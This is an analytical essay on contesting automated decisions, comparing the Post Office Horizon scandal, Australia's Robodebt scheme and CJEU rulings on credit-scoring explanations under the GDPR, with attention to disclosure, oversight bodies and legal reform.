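Most of the pressure came from people who had lost their branches. Alan Bates, who ran a post office in Craig-y-Don, north Wales, refused to accept liability for shortfalls he couldn't investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and by September an action group had formed, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Until then, many sub-postmasters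 had believed they were the only ones affected, and the Post Office had told some of them so.

Members of Parliament took up the sub-postmasters' cause, and in 2012 the Post Office agreed to appoint Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. Its interim report in 2013 had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches between them. The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme. Second Sight later questioned whether the Post Office was keeping money that belonged to sub-postmasters. When the Post Office couldn't match its records to those of a client such as a bank, it held the difference in a suspense account and could later credit it to its own profits.

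In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and ended the mediation scheme, so sub-postmasters who wanted an answer had to sue. Second Sight had skill and some access, but the Post Office, which it was investigating, paid it and could end its work. The same year, the Post Office said publicly that there was no evidence computer faults had caused money to go missing at branches featured in a BBC programme.

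### How 555 claimants got the evidence

Bates and 554 others brought a joint claim in the High Court. They could afford it because Therium, a company that funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, paid for it. The court held one trial about the sub-postmasters' contracts and another about whether Horizon worked.

The most important documents were Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a searchable record of faults, and the reports that its engineers wrote about individual incidents. The claimants asked for the log in April 2016. The Post Office's solicitors replied that disclosure of such documents, "if they exist", was not relevant because the claimants had not set out any factual basis for saying that Horizon was defective. But the claimants needed the log to show what was wrong with Horizon.

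In October 2016 the Post Office accepted that the log existed but said it was irrelevant to the claim. In July 2017 it said the log belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. Its barrister told the judge that the log covered things like printers that needed a kick. Fraser later found that the contract with Fujitsu had plainly entitled the Post Office to the log. The Post Office said it had relied on what Fujitsu told it, and the judge found that Fujitsu had been wrong on several important points.

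The deadlock ended when the Post Office's barrister suggested letting the experts inspect the log. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, went to Fujitsu's premises, found the log highly relevant, and noticed that it referred to the engineers' incident reports. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of those reports in September 2018. Documents kept arriving during the trial, and about 5,000 more log entries appeared in October 2019, months after the trial had ended. Fujitsu had previously said it no longer had those entries.

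Fraser also criticised the claimants for failing to hand over some relevant papers of their own, and for complaining about disclosure without formally applying for most of what they wanted. Getting the evidence took persistence, an expert who knew what to ask for, and a judge who kept demanding explanations in witness statements.

### Two experts and the faults they found

Coyne worked through thousands of log entries and incident reports, about ten times as many as Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert. Worden relied much more on a calculation of how likely faults were to affect the claimants. He estimated that branches had produced about 3.1 million monthly accounts since 2000. The claimants' branches were smaller than average and so, he thought, less exposed, which led him to use a figure of eight million. A fault that had struck 16 times would then have this chance of affecting a particular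 claimant in a particular month:

16 / 8,000,000 = 2 in a million

On this reasoning, Horizon would have had to contain 50,000 such faults for a claimant to have a one in ten chance of being affected in a given month. Worden considered that number absurd, since the experts had found only a handful.

Fraser rejected the whole exercise. Faults did not occur at random across branches, because one affected outreach branches and another affected foreign exchange. The claimants weren't a random sample either, since they had joined the case over unexplained shortfalls. Worden, though highly qualified, made the same mistake as in the invented example. He calculated the chance that a randomly chosen set of accounts would contain a fault, when the court needed to know what had caused shortfalls that had already appeared.

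Fraser was less persuasive when he said he would not have admitted evidence from a statistician at all. A statistician could have pointed out the same errors. Fraser also questioned Worden's practice of adding the chances of two faults, which is a good approximation when the chances are tiny and either fault would be enough. But he did not base his decision on that point, and no statistician could have calculated the true rate of false shortfalls, because Fujitsu had not kept the necessary records.

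Under examination, Worden accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge found more, and concluded that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that there was a material risk that it had caused any given unexplained shortfall. The first online version was slightly better, but not enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Both experts thought the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust.

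Fraser also found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had described this, and the company's witnesses at first disputed his account but later accepted it. Such changes could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. Staff used one powerful form of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Until July 2015, the logs recorded only when privileged users signed on and off, so nobody could establish what they had done. A prosecutor therefore could not safely treat every entry in the accounts as the sub-postmaster's own, although this doesn't show that Fujitsu staff caused many shortfalls.

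Senior Post Office staff had passed up chances to find all this out. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a campaigner's allegations about Horizon. Later that day, a manager told the staff assigned to look into them to "stand down". The Post Office redacted the emails that might have explained why.

### What the case cost and what the claimants kept

The parties settled on 11 December 2019, five days before Fraser handed down his judgment. The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on the claimants' legal costs and their funder's return, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each. Many had lost their homes, their businesses or their savings. Computer Weekly puts the Post Office's spending on the litigation at more than £100 million.

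The claimants therefore won on the main technical questions but were still far worse off than if Horizon had never failed. If they had sued individually, probably none of them could have paid for the work that exposed the faults. Proving what had caused a typical shortfall cost much more than the shortfall itself.

### From the judgment to the quashed convictions

Fraser's judgment, as a civil ruling, could not overturn convictions, but it gave the criminal courts evidence that earlier defendants had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It ruled that where Horizon's data was essential to a prosecution, the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible. It also ruled that the Post Office should not have brought these prosecutions.

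Appeals were slow, and many people did not bring one, some because they wanted nothing more to do with courts or the Post Office. In January 2024 a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, drew more than ten million viewers in its first week, and the government soon announced a law to clear people without individual appeals. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions that met certain criteria, including the type and date of the offence and whether the branch was using Horizon.

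The Act was controversial because Parliament does not normally overturn court verdicts. It also probably cleared some people who had stolen. Ministers accepted this risk, and supporters argued that old records were too poor to separate the guilty from the innocent. By early 2026 the Act had quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice asking for information about their convictions.

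Compensation, which the government pays through several schemes, has also been slow. A person with a quashed conviction can accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for a full assessment. The fixed sum for claimants in the Bates case is £75,000. By 31 January 2026, the schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. A fixed-sum offer took 143 days on average, against a target of 30. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute, but The Justice Gap reported that it had not yet paid anything.

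The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, had the strongest powers of any body that examined Horizon. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. He also concluded that some senior people at the Post Office had known that the first version of Horizon could produce errors. He deferred a fuller account of who was to blame. In 2026 the Cabinet Office began publishing a dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations, on its page *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*.

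Even the inquiry's powers had limits. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, lives in Australia and did not give oral evidence. Williams said he had no adequate means of compelling her to. He also could not convict anyone, and any convictions depend on a police investigation. By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more money and staff.

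### Whether to change the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work properly. Courts in England and Wales were still applying it when the call for evidence closed that April. The ministry was considering treating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

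Supporters of the presumption point out that almost every prosecution now involves digital evidence. If prosecutors had to prove that each phone, camera and bank computer was working, trials would take longer and cost more, even though nobody seriously doubts most of these machines. Guilty defendants could also demand proof that was expensive or impossible to obtain. These are strong objections to bringing back section 69 as it stood.

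Critics reply that the presumption puts the first burden on the person least able to meet it. A defendant needs the error logs to show that a system is unreliable, but may not get them until she has shown some reason to think it is. The Post Office first answered the Bates claimants with this circular reasoning, even though the claimants had lawyers and financial backing. A defendant on legal aid would have had much less chance of overcoming it.

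In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed a two-stage compromise. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose basic documents, such as known error logs, security audits and records of how the operator dealt with faults. If these gave no reason for doubt, the court could still presume that the system was reliable. If they raised doubts or did not exist, the party relying on the system would have to prove that its evidence could be trusted.

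This proposal comes closest to fixing what went wrong in Misra's trial. It would let courts deal quickly with ordinary records, and would have given her expert the documents that Coyne later used. But prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office did not comply. A new rule would have the same weakness if a company could claim, unchecked, that its error log was irrelevant or no longer existed. To enforce the rule, judges would have to be willing to exclude the computer evidence of a party that failed to produce its logs.

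## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It rested on an error that anyone can check with a calculator, whereas the sub-postmasters needed an outside expert, a funder and hundreds of thousands of internal documents to expose the faults in Horizon. Government lawyers warned about the error in 2014, before the scheme began, and tribunal members started ruling against the method in 2016. The government kept using it until November 2019. By then the scheme had claimed 1.73 billion Australian dollars in debts from 433,000 people, according to Belinda Jones in *Fearful and forceless*.

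The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and ran the scheme.

### How averaging created false debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone with irregular work reports her income every fortnight and receives a higher benefit when she earns little. Employers, however, told the tax office only her total pay over a longer period, which could be the whole financial year.

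Human Services had compared these figures for years, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. An overview by the Royal Commission into Robodebt, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme changed this process. The department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past years with as little staff involvement as possible. It asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given.

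Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. When she is out of work she claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, and averaging spreads it over 26 fortnights:

26,000 / 26 = 1,000

On an income of $1,000 she would have been entitled to much less:

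550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 100

She received $550 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each. The debt comes to 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. Human Services also added a 10 per cent penalty to such debts, which would cost her another $585.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, or if she had done all her paid work in one stretch and the employer had reported the exact dates. But Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data and found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings during the scheme, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

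Income averaging also conflicted with the law, which based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal headed for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the way the department assessed income would not change.

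The government's main defence was that it used averaging only as a last resort, when a recipient had been given the chance to supply better information and had not done so. A benefits agency needs some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, but Human Services was writing to former recipients at old addresses, and only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 trials made contact. Others confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, without knowing how the department would use it. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of people in the online scheme had debts based on averaging, so it had become the usual method. The department could still have asked employers for the fortnightly figures, as it had before.

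### What publishing the method achieved

Vredenburgh claims in *The Right to Explanation* that publicising the method let people correct mistaken debts, but events only partly support this. She is right that the missing explanation did harm. The debt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients could not work out what had gone wrong. By January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, had already written to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. Once people knew the method, they could understand the error without knowing anything about software. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, described the error as "a simple issue" in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

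Proving the error was harder, because the woman in the example would have had to show what she earned in particular fortnights as long as five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's own website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. Others found out too late to object. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

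The publicity did not persuade the government to drop averaging either. Ministers defended the scheme, and it ran for almost three more years. Vredenburgh's claim is about individuals correcting their own debts, so this does not refute it. But an explanation is most useful for showing that officials have misapplied a rule, and Human Services was applying its rule as designed. The rule was unlawful, so somebody with power over the whole scheme had to change it.

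### Tribunal rulings that settled one debt at a time

People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At the first tier, a tribunal member heard the applicant in private, normally without anyone from the department, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a fresh hearing at a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

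*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. They accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others. Nearly four in five of these decisions therefore went against the department's method.

In March 2017, Carney made one of the clearest rulings. Before ruling, he required the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department sent no one, and its written reply skipped two questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaging was unlawful because averaged income could not prove that the department had overpaid anyone.

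Carney's ruling settled only the debt before him. The department obeyed such decisions by getting other evidence in that case, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not mention the ruling to tribunal members who heard later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. Each new applicant therefore had to make the argument from the beginning, often without knowing it had already succeeded.

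The department could have appealed to the second tier. Its lawyers reviewed the decisions against it and found no legal error to appeal against, so they should have realised that the scheme was unlawful. Officials instead justified continuing the scheme by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. In May 2018, according to Kyrou, someone advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

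By a rough calculation, the department lost little money by accepting its defeats. The average debt was about $4,000. If the 431 debts were of that size, Human Services would have given up about $1.7 million by cancelling all of them, one-thousandth of the total it was pursuing. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because people may have been more likely to appeal against large debts and some of the rulings came after the scheme ended. As long as few people appealed, the department could lose nearly every appeal without giving up much of the total.

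The head of Social Services had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions but was not told about them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The tribunal was competent and independent enough to reach the right answer, and its rulings gave applicants a remedy. It could not extend that remedy to people who had not appealed.

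### How the Ombudsman came to reassure the public

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, could examine the scheme as a whole. After many complaints, the office began an investigation on its own initiative, which covered whether averaging was lawful.

Social Services sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion, written by one of its own lawyers in 2017, that supported averaging as a last resort. The opinion cited no legislation or court decision for this view. Officials sent the contrary advice from 2014 only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. They claimed that Human Services had since resolved the legal problem by changing the plan to let recipients correct the employer's figures, but the plan had always included that step.

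In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many practical problems but did not question whether the law allowed averaging. He wrote that he was satisfied the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information" and that its rules reflected the law. Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to the report.

The qualification about available information hid the main problem. In the example, the software correctly divides $26,000 by 26 and correctly applies the benefit formula, so an auditor who checked only these steps would find no mistake. The false debt comes from treating an annual total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

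Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the Ombudsman's office, later said that the office would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme if it had seen the 2014 legal advice. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission showed her several documents she had not seen, including 2014 emails about legal problems with averaging. The office had received less than it should have, but it eventually got the 2014 advice and could have asked why that advice contradicted the 2017 opinion. It had also drafted a passage about legality, which the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left out of the published report. Macleod may therefore have been too confident about what her office would have done.

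The Ombudsman also had stronger powers than he used. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, he could issue a formal notice requiring documents or answers, with penalties for not complying. His office only made requests, apparently because it assumed public servants would respond in good faith. It had no power to search the departments' computer systems itself, so it could not easily tell what they had left out.

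For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation had done "more harm than good". The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him not to mention it in his 2019 follow-up report.

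A member of the public would have had good reason to trust the 2017 report. It came from a public official who had no financial stake in the scheme, had examined it directly, and had published criticisms of it. A reader could have found the error in his conclusion only with the unpublished legal advice or enough knowledge of welfare law to spot it alone.

### The court cases that ended averaging

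A client who pays for outside advice can usually decide what to do with it. In 2018, Social Services asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful, after a tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney to rule that it was not. In August the firm sent draft advice that the law did not permit officials to determine entitlement this way. Social Services never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft. Human Services had also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's practical problems, and never took delivery of its critical report.

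Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented both. In March, government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, because she had not earned a steady fortnightly income. The department chose to recalculate her debt on other evidence, reducing it to nil, rather than defend averaging before a judge. It hoped the recalculation would end her case.

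The government's lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions. In September 2019 he advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. The government then settled Amato's case, and as part of the settlement the Federal Court declared that averaged income from employers' reports was not enough for an official to conclude that a debt existed.

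On 19 November 2019, shortly before the parties completed the settlement, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. This was 32 months after Carney's ruling and about three to four years after the first adverse tribunal decisions in 2016. Kyrou dates the end of the scheme to June 2020.

The declaration added little to what tribunal members had already said. But it came from a superior court, was public, and concerned the method itself, so officials could not treat it as a lucky result for one person. Much of the pressure came before any judge had heard full argument, because the department had to decide whether it could defend averaging in open court. Amato and Masterton also had lawyers who knew that the method mattered more than the amount of one debt. These lawyers are a good example of the free advocates Vredenburgh recommends.

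### Refunds and settlements

On the day of the announcement, other recipients started a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of a large group. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the return of the money. The government then agreed to refund paid debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel unpaid ones. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* gives a slightly lower amount, $721 million wrongly taken from around 400,000 people.

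The refunds did not compensate people for the years they had gone without their money, or for the distress of being pursued for a debt they did not owe. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation. The claimants' lawyers later went back to court, relying on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval.

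### What the Royal Commission could do

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge. She issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and streamed the hearings online. In her July 2023 report, Holmes found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis.

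Because there was nothing technically difficult to discover, Holmes needed the documents and testimony from the people who had written them, rather than better technical experts than earlier bodies had. First-tier tribunal members could demand written submissions from the department but could not make its officials attend. The Ombudsman could compel evidence but relied on cooperation instead. The Federal Court could have ordered disclosure, but the government settled both the Amato case and the class action before trial.

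The Royal Commission also had a broader task than the tribunal members, who had to decide whether one person owed a debt. Holmes could ask who had known that the method was unlawful and why they had continued. Each of the earlier bodies had seen only part of what happened, but her account connected the 2014 warning, the false explanation to the Ombudsman, the unpublished tribunal decisions and the unfinished advice from 2018.

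But the royal commission began work nearly three years after the government had stopped averaging incomes. Governments decide whether to set up royal commissions, and a new government set this one up after the parties responsible for Robodebt lost an election. People with debts in 2017 could not have relied on such an inquiry, because the ministers defending the scheme would have had to order it.

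### Findings about officials

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had just begun operating. They were five officials and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved development of the plan in 2015 and later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*).

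The commission later reversed its decision, opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. It found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the plan for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission made no finding of corruption against Morrison or the other three.

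The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the commission had obtained important admissions, but prosecutors could not use them in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough. These admissions suggest that the commission's original prediction about new evidence was wrong. They also show a drawback of the power to force people to answer questions. The law generally prevents those answers from being used against them in a criminal trial, so an inquiry can establish what happened without making a conviction possible.

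### Whether the reforms would stop a similar scheme

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counted 56 and accepted all of them at least in principle. Two were to give departments and their staff a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and to give the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. A 2024 bill included both, and would also let investigators search a department's electronic records remotely. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These changes directly address the withheld advice, but an Ombudsman would still have to be willing to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

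Holmes also recommended that departments make their algorithms and business rules available for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Regular audits would happen whether or not recipients appealed. But to catch another scheme like Robodebt, the auditors would need someone to check whether the rules comply with the law, as well as people who can test the software.

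The most relevant change came in October 2024, when a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report recurring problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally take into account. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these plans, thought that under such rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle the case, much as Human Services tried to do with Masterton by reducing her debt to nil.

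## Credit scoring before the European Court of Justice

Credit agencies treat their scoring methods as trade secrets, so refused applicants seldom learn enough to know whether they have grounds for a challenge. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has ruled twice since 2023 on what such applicants can demand. In the later case, it required a credit agency to explain its assessment to the applicant in terms she could understand, and to show any disputed trade secrets to a regulator or court.

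### A phone contract in Austria

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK, the operator relied on an automated assessment that her finances were too weak. The assessment came from a credit agency that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, the court ruled that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score.

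The ruling was final, but the agency told her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. Although CK had won before both a regulator and a court, she had to go to a second court, Vienna's administrative court, to get the first court's decision enforced.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed:

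- the personal data the agency had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in an age band alike.

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

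The court had good reason to want such a check. The information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency may therefore have described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. CK could notice the contradiction because it was so obvious, but someone with a middling score would probably have believed a false explanation. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people are entitled to enough information to verify an explanation, and how far trade secrecy can limit that information.

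### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. Credit agencies could argue that they made no decisions, because they only supplied a score and their clients decided how to use it. As a result, according to Blasek (2025), applicants in Germany got no information about the score from the bank and only general information from the agency, because the agency had supposedly made no automated decision.

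The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score predicts whether a person will meet future payments and a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract with her. The CJEU had suspended CK's case for 14 months to wait for this ruling.

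Whether the agency has made a decision therefore depends on how its client uses the score. The agency has made a decision if a lender's software rejects everyone below a certain score, but it may not have if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence. The applicant usually can't see which happened.

The SCHUFA ruling did not ban credit scoring. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption covered SCHUFA's scoring.

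### What the applicant sees and what the authority sees

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the agency used. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency can't just send her a complex formula or describe every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse to explain the system because it is too complicated.

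The CJEU also dealt with the contradiction in what the agency had told CK. If the Vienna court finds that the agency used a different profile for the phone operator, she is entitled to see that profile and to have the agency explain how it reached the result.

But CK got less than the expert had recommended. She has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores. Without them, she can't verify for herself that the agency has described the method it actually uses.

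A company that objects to disclosing trade secrets or other people's data can no longer withhold them. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides whether the applicant may see all, some or none of it. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also favoured the agencies in 2014, when, as Blasek notes, it ruled under an older law that secrecy protected a score's formula, its weights and the comparison groups.

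The arrangement is close to the one de Laat proposed, in which oversight bodies inspect models under a duty of secrecy and the people affected get an explanation. Suppose the agency told CK that she would have passed if she had lived in another district. She could object that her address has nothing to do with her finances, or offer the phone operator her bank statements. She still wouldn't know whether address predicts unpaid bills, or whether the agency was telling the truth. The authority could investigate both questions, but it might never have looked at the agency's method if CK had not complained.

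The ruling does not, however, require the authority to test whether the scores are accurate or fair. The authority receives the secret material so that it can decide how much to disclose. It can also compare the formula with the explanation, but the formula and one person's data would not show how the system treats women or immigrants as a group. The authority would have to open a wider investigation to find that out.

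### Taking a complaint further

Under the GDPR, a person who wants an explanation first asks the company, which normally has a month to reply. If the company made an automated decision because a contract required it or because she consented, she can also give her own view, contest the result and insist that a human look at the case.

If the reply is inadequate, she can complain to the data protection authority free of charge, sue the company, or do both. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and update her on the complaint's progress within three months. If it fails to do so, or if she disagrees with its decision, she can take the authority to court. This matters for the reliance argument because it gives her some control over an authority that neglects her case.

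Authorities don't have to wait for a complaint, so they could also demand a company's scoring formula and test it before anyone notices a problem.

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

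Unlike the GDPR's right, Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the final decision, so a bank can't avoid it by having someone approve each refusal. But the organisation that uses the system has the duty to explain, and a bank that buys scores from an agency may not know how the agency calculates them, which was part of the problem before the SCHUFA ruling.

Article 86 also depends on rules that the EU has partly postponed. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay may not apply directly to Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But until companies have to classify and document their systems, an applicant may struggle to show that a high-risk system was involved.

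In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR that would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If this became law, an applicant collecting evidence for a lawsuit against a lender might first have to defend her reasons for asking.

### What happened after the ruling

CK's case went back to the Vienna court, which does not appear to have published a final decision. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she won an enforceable order. The wait also delayed another complaint about a credit agency, which Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) suspended until the CJEU had decided CK's case.

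Austria's data protection authority acted more quickly. Twelve days after the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It said that a general description of their scoring would probably not be enough, and that each explanation had to address the person's own case. Any agency that claimed trade secrecy would have to show the authority the material, and agencies that failed to explain or cooperate could face fines.

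The authority took a tougher decision in September 2025, after complaints initiated by the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb. It prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. The decision, published by noyb (2025), also gave the agency four weeks to provide a complete and intelligible explanation. The authority rejected a request to stop an energy supplier from making automated decisions about its contracts.

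The ban on KSV1870 protects only one person. The agency can keep scoring everyone else the same way unless they also complain or the authority issues a broader order. Australia's welfare department exploited a similar limit when it accepted tribunal rulings against Robodebt but applied each one only to the debt in question. But the Austrian decision is public, so other applicants can at least cite it.

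National courts have also had to decide what applicants must show. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a ruling against an agency that had denied making any automated decisions. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth presumes that a score strongly influenced a company's decision if the company paid for the score, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The burden sensibly falls on the company, since it knows how it uses scores and the applicant doesn't.

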